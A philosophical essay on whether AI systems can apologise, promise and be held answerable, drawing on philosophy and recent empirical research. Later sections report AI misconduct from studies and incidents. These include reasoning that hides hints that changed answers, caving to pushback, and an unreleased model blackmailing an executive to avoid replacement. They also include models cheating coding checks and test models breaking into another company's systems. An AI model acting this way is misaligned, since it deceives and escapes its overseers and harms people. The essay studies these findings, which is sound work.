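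Sparrow thinks Adam has been foolish. Nobody would criticise a man for using an app to work out his mortgage payments, or for letting a garage diagnose his engine. If the advice turned out to be wrong, he could tell himself that he wasn't at fault. But if Adam comes to regret what happened to his father, he will regret his own decision, however good the app was. He could not hand that decision to someone else, as he could hand a sum to anyone good at arithmetic.

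It also matters who gives moral advice. Sparrow points out that the same sentiment can be profound from a moral exemplar and banal on a tea towel. Following Gaita, he thinks some people "stand behind" their words. Their lives show that they understand what is at stake, and their faces and voices show that they are serious. A machine has no such life or face, so Sparrow concludes that it can give moral advice only in the way a book can.

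Sparrow thinks the same about remorse. To believe that a machine felt remorse, we would have to be able to imagine guilt blighting its life, or forgiveness transforming it. We would also have to be able to tell real remorse from pretence, and he thinks nothing a machine produced could remove our doubts.

This casts more doubt on some parts of the reply to Ruth than on others. Her question about the empty bowl asks for a cause, as a question about an engine would. If the camera did mistake a shadow for food, that explains the empty bowl, whatever sort of life the source of the explanation has led. An apology is different, because Daniel's "I'm sorry" is supposed to express how he now sees what he did.

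Sparrow asks too much when he requires a face and body with expressive capacities like ours. People who are almost completely paralysed can apologise by spelling out words with their eyes, and strangers can apologise to each other by letter. Sparrow could reply that we believe them because we know what human life is like, but then the face matters only as a sign of that life. He doubts that a machine could ever have such a life, and suspects that if one did, we would no longer be sure it was a machine. This makes his conclusion very hard to refute, since any counterexample might not count as a machine.

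Deb Roy, who leads a communication research centre at MIT, is more concerned with what a speaker can lose. In the opening lines of his Atlantic essay, reproduced by MIT CCC, he observes that AI systems now offer advice, apologies and promises "while bearing no vulnerability for what they say". Daniel risks what is left of Ruth's trust when he promises to set an alarm, but a machine making the same promise risks nothing.

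Roy (2026), in *Words Without Consequence*, also fears that people will get used to "words without ownership and meaning without accountability". There is some reason to doubt this prediction. Railway stations have played recorded apologies for decades, and passengers still expect friends who say sorry to mean it. But a recording is the same for everyone, whereas a chatbot's apology responds to the details of Ruth's complaint. Until recently, such a response was good evidence that someone had listened.

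The machine could have something to answer for even though it risks nothing, like the tyrant whom nobody could punish. But Ruth has less reason to believe its promise, because people keep their word partly to avoid the consequences of breaking it. She would need some other reason to rely on the machine, such as a good record or a guarantee from the manufacturer.

### Apologies on demand

Suppose Ruth is wrong. The machine fed the cat on time, but a neighbour's cat got in and ate the food. If she wrongly accused Daniel in this way, he would protest. *A Talking Cure for Autonomy Traps* (Rini, 2023) reports that chatbots sometimes apologised and changed their answer when a user told them they were wrong, even if they had just set out overwhelming evidence that they were right. If the machine apologises whenever someone complains, Ruth can't tell from its apology whether it did anything wrong.

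Rini describes chatbots as imitation agents that bend to our will. Companies make them this way because they want products that don't offend customers. Even apparent defiance may be a kind of obedience. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife, but only after he had pressed it to speak as its "shadow self". When chatbots refuse a request, Rini thinks, they are applying their maker's prohibitions, and they usually say that they can't do it rather than that they object to it.

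Rini worries mainly about the chatbot's user. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget watched children playing marbles and found that those who helped make the rules followed them better than those who saw them as orders from above. He concluded that people learn to govern themselves by giving and taking reasons as equals. Rini takes this to mean that giving orders is also bad for the person who gives them, because someone who never has to justify a whim has no reason to question it. Parents of small children face the temptation to give orders without justifying them, and chatbot users now face it too.

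Rini therefore advises us to treat chatbots, at least sometimes, as if they were autonomous, by asking for their opinions, inviting them to disagree, and demanding their reasons. The advice is for our sake, not theirs, and Rini compares it to Kant's argument that we should be kind to dogs so that we don't become callous towards people, though Rini thinks Kant was wrong about dogs.

Ruth can assess a reason without knowing whether anyone holds it, so she can demand reasons from a machine even if, in Rini's view, it has none of its own. If the machine recommends an expensive brand of cat food, she can ask why and judge the explanation. Rini hopes this will also protect us from companies that use chatbots to manipulate us, because arguing with the chatbots will expose the companies' motives. That is optimistic, since a skilled salesman has a reply to every question, and Rini admits that it is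 partly a matter of faith.

A chatbot's readiness to give in is a less permanent problem than its lack of a human life, because developers can train it to be firmer. Ruth's machine might then reply that the cat ate at eight o'clock, show her the video, and change its account only if she produced better evidence. Its apologies would still not express remorse, but she could learn something from them.

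### Sampling and commitment

A large language model writes its reply one piece at a time. At each step, it calculates how probable every possible next piece is and picks one, usually with some randomness. If Ruth asked the same question twice, she might get an apology the first time and a complaint about the lighting the second. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) argues that the model chose neither reply.

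Keshet starts from the claim that only beings that can commit themselves are morally responsible. Such a being must have thoughts that mean something to it and be able to regard its actions as its own. A woman who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't one is mistaken. But a thermometer that wrongly shows 22 degrees is broken rather than mistaken, because its display is about the temperature only for the people who read it. Keshet thinks language models are like the thermometer, even those that write out long chains of reasoning before answering, because they produce the reasoning in the same way as the answer.

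The randomness matters less than Keshet's title suggests. Engineers can turn it off, so that the model always picks the most probable continuation, and Keshet would still deny that the model was committed to anything. Daniel's promise would bind him even if a random event in his brain determined whether he remembered the cat at eight o'clock.

Keshet also writes that models sample only when people use them, not during training. This is true of the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict human text. But developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which the model samples its own answers and the training makes high-scoring ones more likely. So more than the statistics of human writing has shaped the model's answers, though this doesn't show that they mean anything to the model.

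The argument therefore depends on the claim about meaning. Functionalists, who think a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role, would say that a system organised in the right way has real thoughts. Keshet replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs is not enough. Most functionalists would agree, because they also care about what happens between input and output. So Keshet has to say what meaning requires beyond the right organisation, and how we could tell whether a system had it.

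His most useful example is a model that argues for keeping promises in one conversation and for breaking them in another, and treats neither view as binding. Plenty of people do the same, but their friends can confront them with what they said last week. A chatbot that keeps nothing from one conversation to the next has no memory of what it said last week. The problem seems to be as much a lack of memory as a lack of meaning, and engineers know how to add memory.

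### An answer from something that is not to blame

Daniel Tigard, who denies that machines create a special responsibility gap, thinks engineers should design some of them, such as robotic assistants and personal AI programs, to answer us. By "technological answerability" he means the capacity to recognise when people are demanding an answer and to respond accordingly. He thinks people need a connection to the world around them to live well, and that technology can cut them off from it, especially when they can't tell why it behaves as it does. He is concerned with this connection much more than with guilt. A machine that could tell Ruth about the shadow would restore a little of that connection.

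Kropf (2026) argues in *Should Care Robots Answer?* that a robot can be morally answerable without being accountable. On his account, we may demand an explanation from someone when their action affected other people's interests or when there is another good reason to ask. How much blame the person deserves depends largely on the quality of the explanation.

Kropf denies that people have to answer only for what they do intentionally. Suppose a robot bumps into a nurse, who bumps into a patient, who spills hot coffee on herself. The patient didn't see the robot, so she asks the nurse what he was doing. He didn't mean to push her, but she is entitled to ask. If people had to answer only for intentional actions, we would need to know their intentions before we were allowed to ask about them.

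He then imagines a care home where a resident called Carry tells funny stories about another resident, Tom, that he had told her in confidence. Tom is upset. The next day, a robot running a group discussion reveals Tom's private information in much the same way. Tom was entitled to an explanation from Carry, and Kropf sees no reason why he shouldn't demand one from the robot too, since it has affected his interests just as much. The robot might say "I'm sorry Tom", or display a message that it didn't mean to make him angry. Kropf accepts that this wouldn't express real remorse, but thinks it can still be an answer.

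The message is a poor example because it claims that the robot didn't mean to make Tom angry. If the robot had no intentions towards Tom, that is true, but it would be equally true of a filing cabinet. Tom would learn more from a message explaining that the robot repeated what he had told it on Tuesday because nothing in its records marked the story as private. He could then ask what else it had on record and tell it to keep those things private.

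These follow-up questions help answer the objection that Kropf's standard is too low. A car also displays a warning when something is wrong with the engine, and nobody thinks it is answering for the breakdown. But the car can't respond if the driver doubts the warning or asks about a different fault. A robot that can take part in such an exchange does some of what Daniel did for Ruth.

Kropf thinks robots fall short on sincerity. A good explanation has to be sincere and appeal to standards that others could accept. He argues that robots can meet the second requirement because designers build those standards in, but that they can be sincere only in the minimal sense that what they say reliably reflects the processes that guided them. He assumes that they won't deliberately deceive anyone. That assumption is less safe for a robot that speaks through a large language model, since such models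 can give accounts of themselves that don't match what they did.

Kropf also considers the objection, from Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä, that a robot has no history of its own because programmers made it what it is. Manipulated people may be less responsible because someone has overridden their earlier character. Kropf replies that a robot had no earlier character to override. This answers the comparison with manipulation well, but it doesn't answer Sparrow's point, because a being without a past also has no life to stand behind its words.

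The robot can tell Tom what happened, but it may not be able to assure him that it won't happen again, because the care home could change the robot's settings tomorrow. Kropf objects that sending Tom straight to the designers ignores the robot's own part. But Tom can ask the designers as well as the robot, and he will have to ask them for some of what he wants.

### A position rather than an ability

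Drawing on Brandom's picture of people who hold one another to their claims, Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that being able to commit oneself is a position among such people. Whoever occupies it can be challenged and sanctioned, and suffers the consequences when others stop accepting their word. Fenoglio therefore thinks asking which abilities a machine lacks is the wrong approach. Similarly, someone may know more law than any judge and still be unable to sentence anyone, because nobody has appointed her.

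Fenoglio thinks people fill every role in any exchange with a language model. They decide whether its output is correct, and they are accountable for acting on it. If nobody reads the output, it has no standing. A more capable model doesn't change this, though it makes it easier to forget. When a chatbot invents a fact, for example, readers are holding the text to their own standard, and Fenoglio would say the chatbot hasn't broken a commitment to the truth because it never had one.

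Fenoglio applies this to an incident in July 2026, when AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The models acted faster than anyone could supervise them and in ways nobody had planned. But people had chosen the objective and set the permissions, and people had to answer for the break-in. He concludes that losing control of a machine does not transfer responsibility to it.

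Fenoglio is right that passing a test of ability is not the same as being appointed to a position. But people can refuse someone a position that they ought to grant, as slave owners did to the people they enslaved. The refusal was wrong partly because of what those people were able to do. So abilities matter to who should have this position, even if they don't settle who has it. Fenoglio denies only that a machine could acquire the position by becoming more capable. He leaves open whether future institutions could give it to machines.

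Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn make this position more specific in *AI Assertion*, arguing that something can assert a claim only if its output has the function of describing how things are and those it deals with can sanction it. A model trained only to continue text lacks that function, because continuing a false text well means adding more falsehoods. A model with further training in accuracy may have it, but Butlin and Viebahn think such models still can't be sanctioned.

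If Daniel falsely claims to have fed the cat, Ruth can reproach him, stop believing him and warn the neighbours. She can stop believing the machine too, and its maker may retrain it after enough complaints. But retraining looks more like a repair than a sanction, and someone other than Ruth carries it out. Butlin and Viebahn accept that people can use AI systems to make assertions on their behalf. If the manufacturer uses the chatbot to tell customers that the machine is safe for kittens, the manufacturer has made that assertion, and Ruth can hold the manufacturer to it.

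### Supplying what is missing

Engineers and institutions might be able to provide sanctions and memory. Ruth's machine could keep a permanent record of what it had told her and check it before making another promise. It could also lose permissions after a bad weekend, so that it might need her approval to skip one of the cat's meals until it had gone six months without a mistake. This is much like asking Daniel for her key back, and it would protect the cat even if nothing mattered to the machine.

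It is harder to say what would bear the penalty. The language model that wrote Ruth's apology may be writing to thousands of other customers at the same moment. The manufacturer may also replace the model next month, whereas Daniel can't escape a promise by being replaced with a newer version of himself. Ruth would need to know whether the promise binds the model, the machine in her kitchen or the account she logs in to.

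Companies have a similar problem, because their employees come and go. The law solves it by giving a company a registered name and assets of its own, so a customer can sue it over what a former employee did. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the European Commission consider a similar legal status for the most sophisticated robots, as "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. Critics feared that this would let manufacturers escape responsibility.

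The law could prevent that by keeping manufacturers liable too, but it is unclear what Ruth would then gain from electronic personhood. If the machine paid the vet from a fund in its own name, the money would have come from the manufacturer, which would probably have added it to the machine's price. Insurance would pay her just as well, and nobody thinks an insurance policy answers for what happened.

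Losing permissions would be more than a way of controlling the machine only if the machine took that possibility into account before acting, as Daniel might when he thinks about what Ruth will say. Designers could try to train it to value its permissions. If they succeeded, the machine would be more like Daniel in one respect, but it might be harder to trust, because it would have a reason to hide its mistakes, as people do when they fear punishment, and perhaps a reason to resist being switched off.

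A safer design would make the machine respond to the complaint itself. If it learned that the cat had gone hungry, it would look for what went wrong, report it, and change what it did, without needing to protect anything of its own. That is close to the equivalent of guilt that Björnsson and Hess find in companies. It wouldn't satisfy Butlin and Viebahn if a sanction has to be bad for its target. But sanctions on speakers are largely meant to keep what they say reliable, and if the machine were reliable without them, Ruth would have little reason to want them.

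Someone other than the manufacturer would also have to keep the record of what the machine promised, because a promise is worth very little if the manufacturer can delete the record of it.

### Giving reasons to a machine

So far people have demanded reasons from machines, but a company can also give reasons to a machine. In January 2026 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published a constitution describing the character and values it wants Claude to have. The company uses the document in training and wrote it mainly for Claude to read. The constitution contains a few absolute prohibitions, but Anthropic mostly tries to explain its reasons rather than just give orders, hoping that Claude will understand them and agree. Anthropic also wants Claude to take ownership of its mistakes.

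The constitution leaves open whether Claude is a moral patient, but Anthropic takes the possibility seriously enough to apologise to any of its models that it may already have wronged.

When we explain a rule to someone, we usually treat them as able to judge it. Parents bring a child into the practice of giving reasons this way, and Rini would presumably welcome it. But there is also a purely practical motive, because a model that has learned the reasons for a rule may cope better with cases the rule doesn't cover. Véliz's machine could have done so if it had known why it shouldn't make people cry. So Anthropic's explanations do not show that it regards Claude as someone to whom it owes them.

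Agreement is also hard to interpret when the company that wants it does the training. Anthropic acknowledges this and does not treat Claude's endorsement of the constitution as strong evidence that the constitution is right. The relationship is also unequal. Claude may object, but Anthropic asks it not to undermine people's ability to correct it, at least for now. Anthropic has made Claude some promises, which Claude can't enforce. In Piaget's terms, this is still a relationship of authority, though Anthropic gives reasons. Parents are in the same position with a four-year-old, who can't enforce a promise either, but other adults can step in on the child's behalf.

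### The people who owe the explanation

Mark Coeckelbergh once suggested that robots might be "quasi-moral" if they appeared to have emotions. In a 2020 article, he assigns the duty of explaining what AI systems do to people. He points out that most discussions of responsibility focus on what the agent knew and controlled, but the agent is also responsible *to* someone. People affected by an AI system may demand reasons for what happened to them, and those who build and use the system should be able to provide those reasons.

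On Coeckelbergh's view, engineers should make AI systems explainable so that a doctor who relies on an automated diagnosis can answer her patient. This is a different reason from finding faults or satisfying a regulator. It also suggests that a good explanation would tell the patient which of his symptoms counted, whether anyone checked the result, and what he can do if it is wrong, rather than give a complete description of the system's calculations, which would be useless to him.

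Sometimes nobody can explain what a system did. The inventor in Vallor and Vierkant's example still had to answer to her patient, and could at least have told him why she chose to rely on something she didn't understand. Sparrow reaches a similar position from his claim that machines cannot be moral. If a machine acts in a way its designers and users could not foresee, some of them are still responsible for what it does, and when the stakes are high this may be a strong reason not to use the machine.

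Coeckelbergh and Kropf disagree less than they seem to. Tom can ask the robot what it said about him and why. He can then ask the care home manager why a robot that knew his secrets was running a group discussion. Only the manager can decide whether it will run another one. But she wasn't in the room, so she has to rely partly on the robot's account. If that account is false, she may unknowingly give Tom a false explanation.

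## Tests of AI systems: their explanations and what is at stake for them

The care home manager can't tell whether the robot's account is true just by reading it. Researchers can test a model's explanation by changing something that affects its behaviour and checking whether the explanation mentions the change. They have also tested how models respond to challenges and to moral reasons, and have looked inside them for states that work like emotions.

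### Hints that go unmentioned

Many current language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Suppose a model answers B to a chemistry question, then answers C when researchers ask again and add that a professor favours C. If its reasoning the second time discusses only chemistry, it omits the professor's opinion, which changed the answer.

Researchers at Anthropic ran a test of this kind in 2025 with six types of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so greater detail was not a sign of greater honesty. When reinforcement learning led a model to exploit hints for reward, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

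Young repeated the test on twelve models that anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer. Some hints attributed this answer to a Stanford professor, others to the model's own choice in an earlier conversation, and others to unauthorised access to the answer key. In about 10,000 cases, a model switched to the answer in the hint. Another model judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70 per cent of these cases. The rate ranged from 40 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size made little difference. Models acknowledged the hint about the answer key 79 per cent of the time, the hint about the professor 54 per cent, and the hint about their own earlier answer only 36 per cent.

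The rates depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39 per cent in Anthropic's test and 75 per cent in Young's, which used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, reported 59 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model not trained to reason. Reasoning training seems to help a good deal, but all these studies found that models often leave out a hint that changed their answer.

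Young also used a rough keyword count to compare the reasoning with the final answer, the part most people read. The reasoning mentioned the hint in about 88 per cent of cases, but the final answer did so in only 29 per cent. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero.

This differs from human confabulation, because the shoppers who chose the last pair of stockings did not know that its position had influenced them, whereas these models had usually just written the hint down. This looks like concealment, but the models may have left the hint out because people generally use a final answer to argue that it is correct, not to describe how they reached it. A student who copied the answer to a problem might still write out a valid proof.

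The test addresses answerability, specifically whether a person can get a true account of what a model did. To pass, a model would have to disclose what changed its answer, either in the text the person reads or at least when asked. The researchers did not ask the models afterwards why they had changed their answers, so they did not test the second possibility. Developers who reported on their own models in 2026 generally treated the chain of thought as useful for catching misconduct but not as a complete record of why a model acted as it did.

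### Noticing a planted concept

A model can acknowledge a hint just by rereading the question. Lindsey (2026), who works at Anthropic, tested whether models can report something that appears nowhere in the text in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. A model represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers called activations. Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations when it received the request "Tell me about bread", then subtracted its average activations for other words to get a pattern that stood for bread. He told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought.

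Lindsey set four requirements for introspection:

- The report has to be accurate.
- It has to depend on the internal state, so that a different state would have led to a different report.
- This dependence has to be internal, which rules out a model that works out its state by reading its own earlier words.
- The model has to register the state before describing it, and not simply blurt out the word.

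He had only indirect evidence for the last of these.

At the most effective settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept about 20 per cent of the time. With no concept injected, the released models made no false claims of detection in 100 trials. In one failure, a model injected with the concept of the ocean denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm.

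Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing excuses. He inserted the unrelated word "bread" into a conversation as if the model had said it, then asked whether the model had meant to. By default, the model called it an accident. But if he had also inserted the pattern for "bread" into its earlier activations, the model tended to accept the word as intentional. It seems to have checked a record of its earlier state to distinguish what it meant from what merely happened, much as Finney did at his trial. However, it also claimed to have meant a word it had never chosen, like the people in the park who defended opinions they didn't hold.

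Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts on two large models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best settings, Qwen detected an injection 54 per cent of the time, but it never named the right concept more than 14 per cent of the time. Three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something unusual has happened but often make up what it was, and they compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their own behaviour.

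They also checked whether an injection just makes a model more likely to say yes. At one setting, Qwen claimed 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed 16 per cent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It detected real injections more often than it gave these answers, so a bias towards yes does not explain the whole effect, but it is a good reason not to take any single report at face value.

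The ability also depends on training. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a version of Google's Gemma 3 that had received only the first stage of training claimed to detect injections about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not there was one. The later version made no false claims but detected only 11 per cent of injections. When researchers suppressed its learned tendency to refuse requests, it detected 64 per cent, and its false claims rose to 7 per cent. The researchers suspect that developers teach models to deny having thoughts, which hides some of what the models can detect. If so, a model's denial of inner states is weak evidence, as is its claim to have them.

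Like the hint test, this one concerns whether a model can explain itself truthfully. A model would meet the condition if it could reliably identify the causes of its ordinary decisions, and no model has come close. Noticing a planted thought about bread is much simpler than knowing why one did something. Fenoglio thinks no test of what a model can do, even one it passed perfectly, could show that its reports count as commitments.

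### Giving way under challenge

If Daniel tells Ruth that he fed the cat on Friday and she asks if he is sure, he should think again, then change his answer if he finds a mistake and keep it if he doesn't. Even people who confabulate could meet this condition. A model would meet it if, when questioned, it changed wrong answers much more readily than right ones because it had found the errors.

In early tests, models often gave up correct answers when challenged. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) recounts that Philippe Laban and colleagues found that models reversed about 46 per cent of their answers when a user asked "are you sure?", and that their accuracy fell by 17 per cent on average. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes two small models that abandoned about 42 per cent of their correct answers under pressure and corrected only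 about 13 per cent of their wrong ones. *Not One Belief* (2026) likewise reports that empty challenges led models to abandon correct answers but not to correct wrong ones.

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, suspected that many tests had not given models enough space to think. He gave small models multiple-choice questions, replied to each answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and limited the length of the next reply before recording a final answer. One model, Qwen3-4B, corrected 12 per cent of its wrong answers when it could write only about 70 words, and 43 per cent when it could write several hundred. The share of right answers it abandoned rose only from 8 to 14 per cent.

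Whether the challenge helps overall depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If *a* is the share of questions it first answered correctly, *c* the share of wrong answers it corrects, and *k* the share of right answers it abandons, then

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*.

Qwen3-4B started with 66 per cent of its answers right. It gained 0.34 × 0.43, or about 15 percentage points, from corrections and lost 0.66 × 0.14, or about 9 points, from abandoned answers, so the challenge raised its accuracy by roughly 6 points. Accuracy can therefore rise even if a model often gives way for no good reason. The more answers a model has right at the start, the more it can lose from an empty challenge.

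Making a model less likely to give in may also make it less likely to correct its mistakes. Lee altered Qwen3-4B's activations so that it stopped abandoning right answers, but its correction rate fell from 14 per cent to under 2 per cent. The model was answering without reasoning, and longer replies seemed to separate the tendency to abandon right answers from the tendency to correct wrong ones, so a model that reasons before answering might not face the same trade-off. Lee tested only small models, but his results suggest that developers who train a chatbot not to give in should check that it can still correct its mistakes.

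He also found that a polite concession does not always mean a changed answer. Another model, OLMo-2 7B, began 80 per cent of its full replies with a concession such as "You're right" but abandoned only a fifth of its correct answers. Ruth would do better to ignore the opening of such a reply and read the end.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 240 short moral stories. They replayed each conversation with and without one line of pushback from the user, so they could subtract the changes a model would have made anyway. The user either gave the opposite opinion or questioned the model's verdict without offering another.

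A model that kept its verdict under one kind of pressure might change it under the other. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often when the user was fairly confident of the opposite view, but only 5 points more often when the user mildly questioned the verdict. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13 and 22 points. Claude Opus 5 was hardly affected by either kind of pressure. This isn't necessarily a success, because the stories had no agreed right answers, and a model that never changed its verdict would get the same result.

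Models gave way to disagreement much more often on stories where their repeated answers had been divided. This is fairly reasonable, since anyone should be readier to reconsider when unsure. But Claude Sonnet 5 also gave way on stories where it had given the same answer every time. In one, someone poured water on an open wound to clean it. The model had called this acceptable 21 times out of 21, but in one replay a single line of confident disagreement changed its answer to "wrong". The user gave no reason, and a person who changed her mind like this would seem to be deferring rather than thinking.

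Giving a model an explanation for its verdict did little to stop it from giving way when challenged. Huang and Zhang inserted explanations that the model had generated itself into its side of the conversation before the challenge. On average, this made it only about 3 points less likely to give way than a bare verdict did. Text of the same length that claimed careful thought but contained no argument had much of the same effect. Daniel's reasons commit him to what follows from them, but the model's reasons seem to have mattered less than the appearance of having reasons.

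Huang and Zhang also gave six of the models arithmetic problems, which have right answers. Under most kinds of civil pressure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 redid the calculation in at least 70 per cent of its replies, compared with 15 per cent when nobody challenged it, and the great majority of these recalculations reached the right answer. This is the best evidence so far of a model meeting the condition. When the user expressed a confident opinion, Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones, usually without showing any work. In one case it announced a recalculation, showed no work, and gave a new wrong number.

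Arithmetic is a favourable case because a model can check it without help. When Ruth complains about the cat, the model may have nothing to recalculate and has to judge whether her complaint is a good one.

### Good reasons and the model's own reasons

People often like the moral explanations that models give. Eyal Aharoni and colleagues (2024) asked 299 Americans to compare explanations of why various acts were wrong. Participants did not know that GPT-4 had written some of them, and generally rated those more highly than the ones people had written. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the Ethicist, an advice column in the *New York Times*. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than his.

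These studies measure how good an explanation seems to readers. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, warn that fluent, responsive language gives people a strong impression of a mind behind it, whether or not there is other evidence of one. Even an explanation that deserves its high rating may not describe why the model acted as it did.

Suppose a software update resets the clock in Ruth's machine, and the cat misses a day's meals. She asks the chatbot why. It replies that the cat is overweight, that vets advise against overfeeding, and that a short fast does a healthy cat little harm. The cat's weight had nothing to do with the missed meals, though readers might find the answer thoughtful and its first two claims might be true. If Ruth believes the reply, she won't fix the clock.

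Ruth is asking the machine to answer for something, so she wants to know what it took into account when it acted. That wouldn't matter if she only wanted advice on how much to feed the cat. A model trained on millions of human justifications can produce a good reason for almost anything, so the quality of a reason is poor evidence that the model acted on it.

Haas, Bridgers and Manzini, with co-authors at Google DeepMind and several universities, published a roadmap in *Nature* in 2026 for testing whether models have moral competence. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the magazine of co-author Joshua May's university, a model shows moral performance if it gives appropriate answers, and moral competence if it gives them on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

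The roadmap identifies three difficulties in testing competence. One is that models have probably seen most existing moral problems, along with people's commentary on them, so they may be repeating what they have read. Haas and colleagues therefore recommend problems that models are unlikely to have met. One such problem involves artificial insemination within a family, which makes a child's father also the child's half-brother. A model that had only learned which words go with condemnation might call this incest, even though no relatives have had sex.

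Another difficulty is that many considerations can bear on a moral question, and which ones matter depends on the situation. Lying to one's wife is usually wrong, but not if the lie protects a surprise party. The day of the week makes no difference. Researchers can change such details one at a time and see whether the model's answer changes when the detail matters and not otherwise. They also need to vary the format, because models have sometimes given opposite answers to multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same question.

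This method can show whether a good reason the model gives is the one it acted on. If Ruth's machine also skips meals for thin cats, the cat's weight was not its reason. If it skips meals only for overweight cats, however she describes them, their weight is probably influencing its decision. Fischer and Ravizza's test of moral responsibility relies on a similar pattern.

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar also argue that existing tests focus too much on verdicts and too little on the reasoning behind them. In an earlier study with two other colleagues (2025), they compared six models with ordinary people and professional philosophers. On familiar moral stories, the models generally reasoned better than the ordinary people. But when the researchers hid the morally relevant facts among irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than people. The familiar stories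 had been written with the relevant facts already picked out, whereas someone in a real situation, such as a neighbour who finds a cat shut in a cupboard, has to work out which facts matter.

The third difficulty is that moral standards vary between cultures. Haas and colleagues suggest that developing tests for different cultures may require a global effort. Judging by Barrett's experiment, a test that rewarded large allowances for honest mistakes would suit Los Angeles better than Yasawa.

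A model that passed such tests would have shown that it can respond to moral reasons, and so could consider objections other people might raise to its conduct. It would be much closer to the robot Semler imagines. May does not think any current system is morally competent, but he thinks future ones might be. But passing the tests would not show whether other people's complaints matter to the model beyond helping it find the right answer.

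### Emotion concepts that change behaviour

Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to that question in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, and recorded the activation pattern that went with each. They then looked for the same patterns in other situations. For instance, the fear pattern grew stronger as the dose of a painkiller that a user reported taking rose to dangerous levels.

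These patterns also affect what the model does. In one test, the model plays an email assistant at a company. It learns that the company is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early version of the model, which Anthropic never released, used blackmail in 22 per cent of trials. It did so more often when the researchers strengthened the pattern for desperation, and less often when they strengthened the one for calm.

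They found something similar when they set programming tasks that the model could not complete honestly. Strengthening desperation made the model more likely to cheat by writing code that passed the checks without solving the problem. Sometimes its written reasoning remained composed and methodical throughout, so someone who read only that explanation would have missed a state that helped to cause the cheating.

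The researchers call these states "functional emotions" because they influence the model's behaviour in some of the ways that emotions influence ours, but they don't claim that the model feels anything. The model learned the patterns largely from human writing, and it uses them both to represent the feelings of fictional characters and to shape its own replies. It is only partly like a novelist who writes convincingly about a desperate man without being desperate, because the patterns also change what the model does, whereas writing about desperation doesn't normally lead a novelist to blackmail anyone.

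This research bears on whether a model has a stake in others' feelings but does not test it directly. Fear about a user's overdose might be more like concern for the user's welfare than concern about what the user thinks of the model. Researchers could look for something like guilt. They might tell a model that it had harmed someone, and vary whether this was true and whether the person resented it. An equivalent of guilt would appear when the model learned that it really had done wrong, and would be weaker or absent when it could see that the accusation was false. If researchers weakened this response, the model would also be less likely to put things right.

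A model that passed the test would have the sort of state that Björnsson and Hess attribute to companies. Véliz would still say that nothing matters to the model unless it feels something, and experiments on activations alone are unlikely to change her mind.

### Machines that can break down

In *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines* (2019), Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio say they think engineers have chosen the wrong starting point. They point out that machines pursue goals that people give them, and that success or failure makes no difference to the machine. Living things must keep their temperature, energy and so on within limits or they die. This regulation is called homeostasis, and Damasio thinks feelings are how a mind registers how well the regulation is going.

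Man and Damasio propose building robots that face a similar task. They suggest soft materials full of sensors, so that a robot could detect a tear or dangerous pressure anywhere on its body and act to protect itself. They hope such a machine would come to evaluate events by how they affect its survival, and that this would give it something equivalent to feelings.

A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger when its battery is low, but nobody supposes that it minds running out of power. Man and Damasio want a machine's condition to also affect how it perceives and thinks. Man, Damasio and Hartmut Neven (2022) built a simple version, a program that learned to classify images. The images it classified could improve or impair its ability to learn, roughly as food and poison affect an animal. It adapted better than an ordinary program when the meanings of the images kept changing. This shows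 that vulnerability can be useful to a machine, but it does not show that anything matters to the machine.

The proposal addresses the condition that a moral agent must be able to be hurt. A machine would meet a minimal version of this condition if damage threatened its ability to keep functioning and it organised its behaviour around avoiding that damage. But it would then be more like a crab than like Daniel. To support the thesis that being vulnerable to harm helps one understand it, researchers would have to show that such machines recognised harms to other beings better than equally capable machines without this vulnerability. Nobody seems to have done this.

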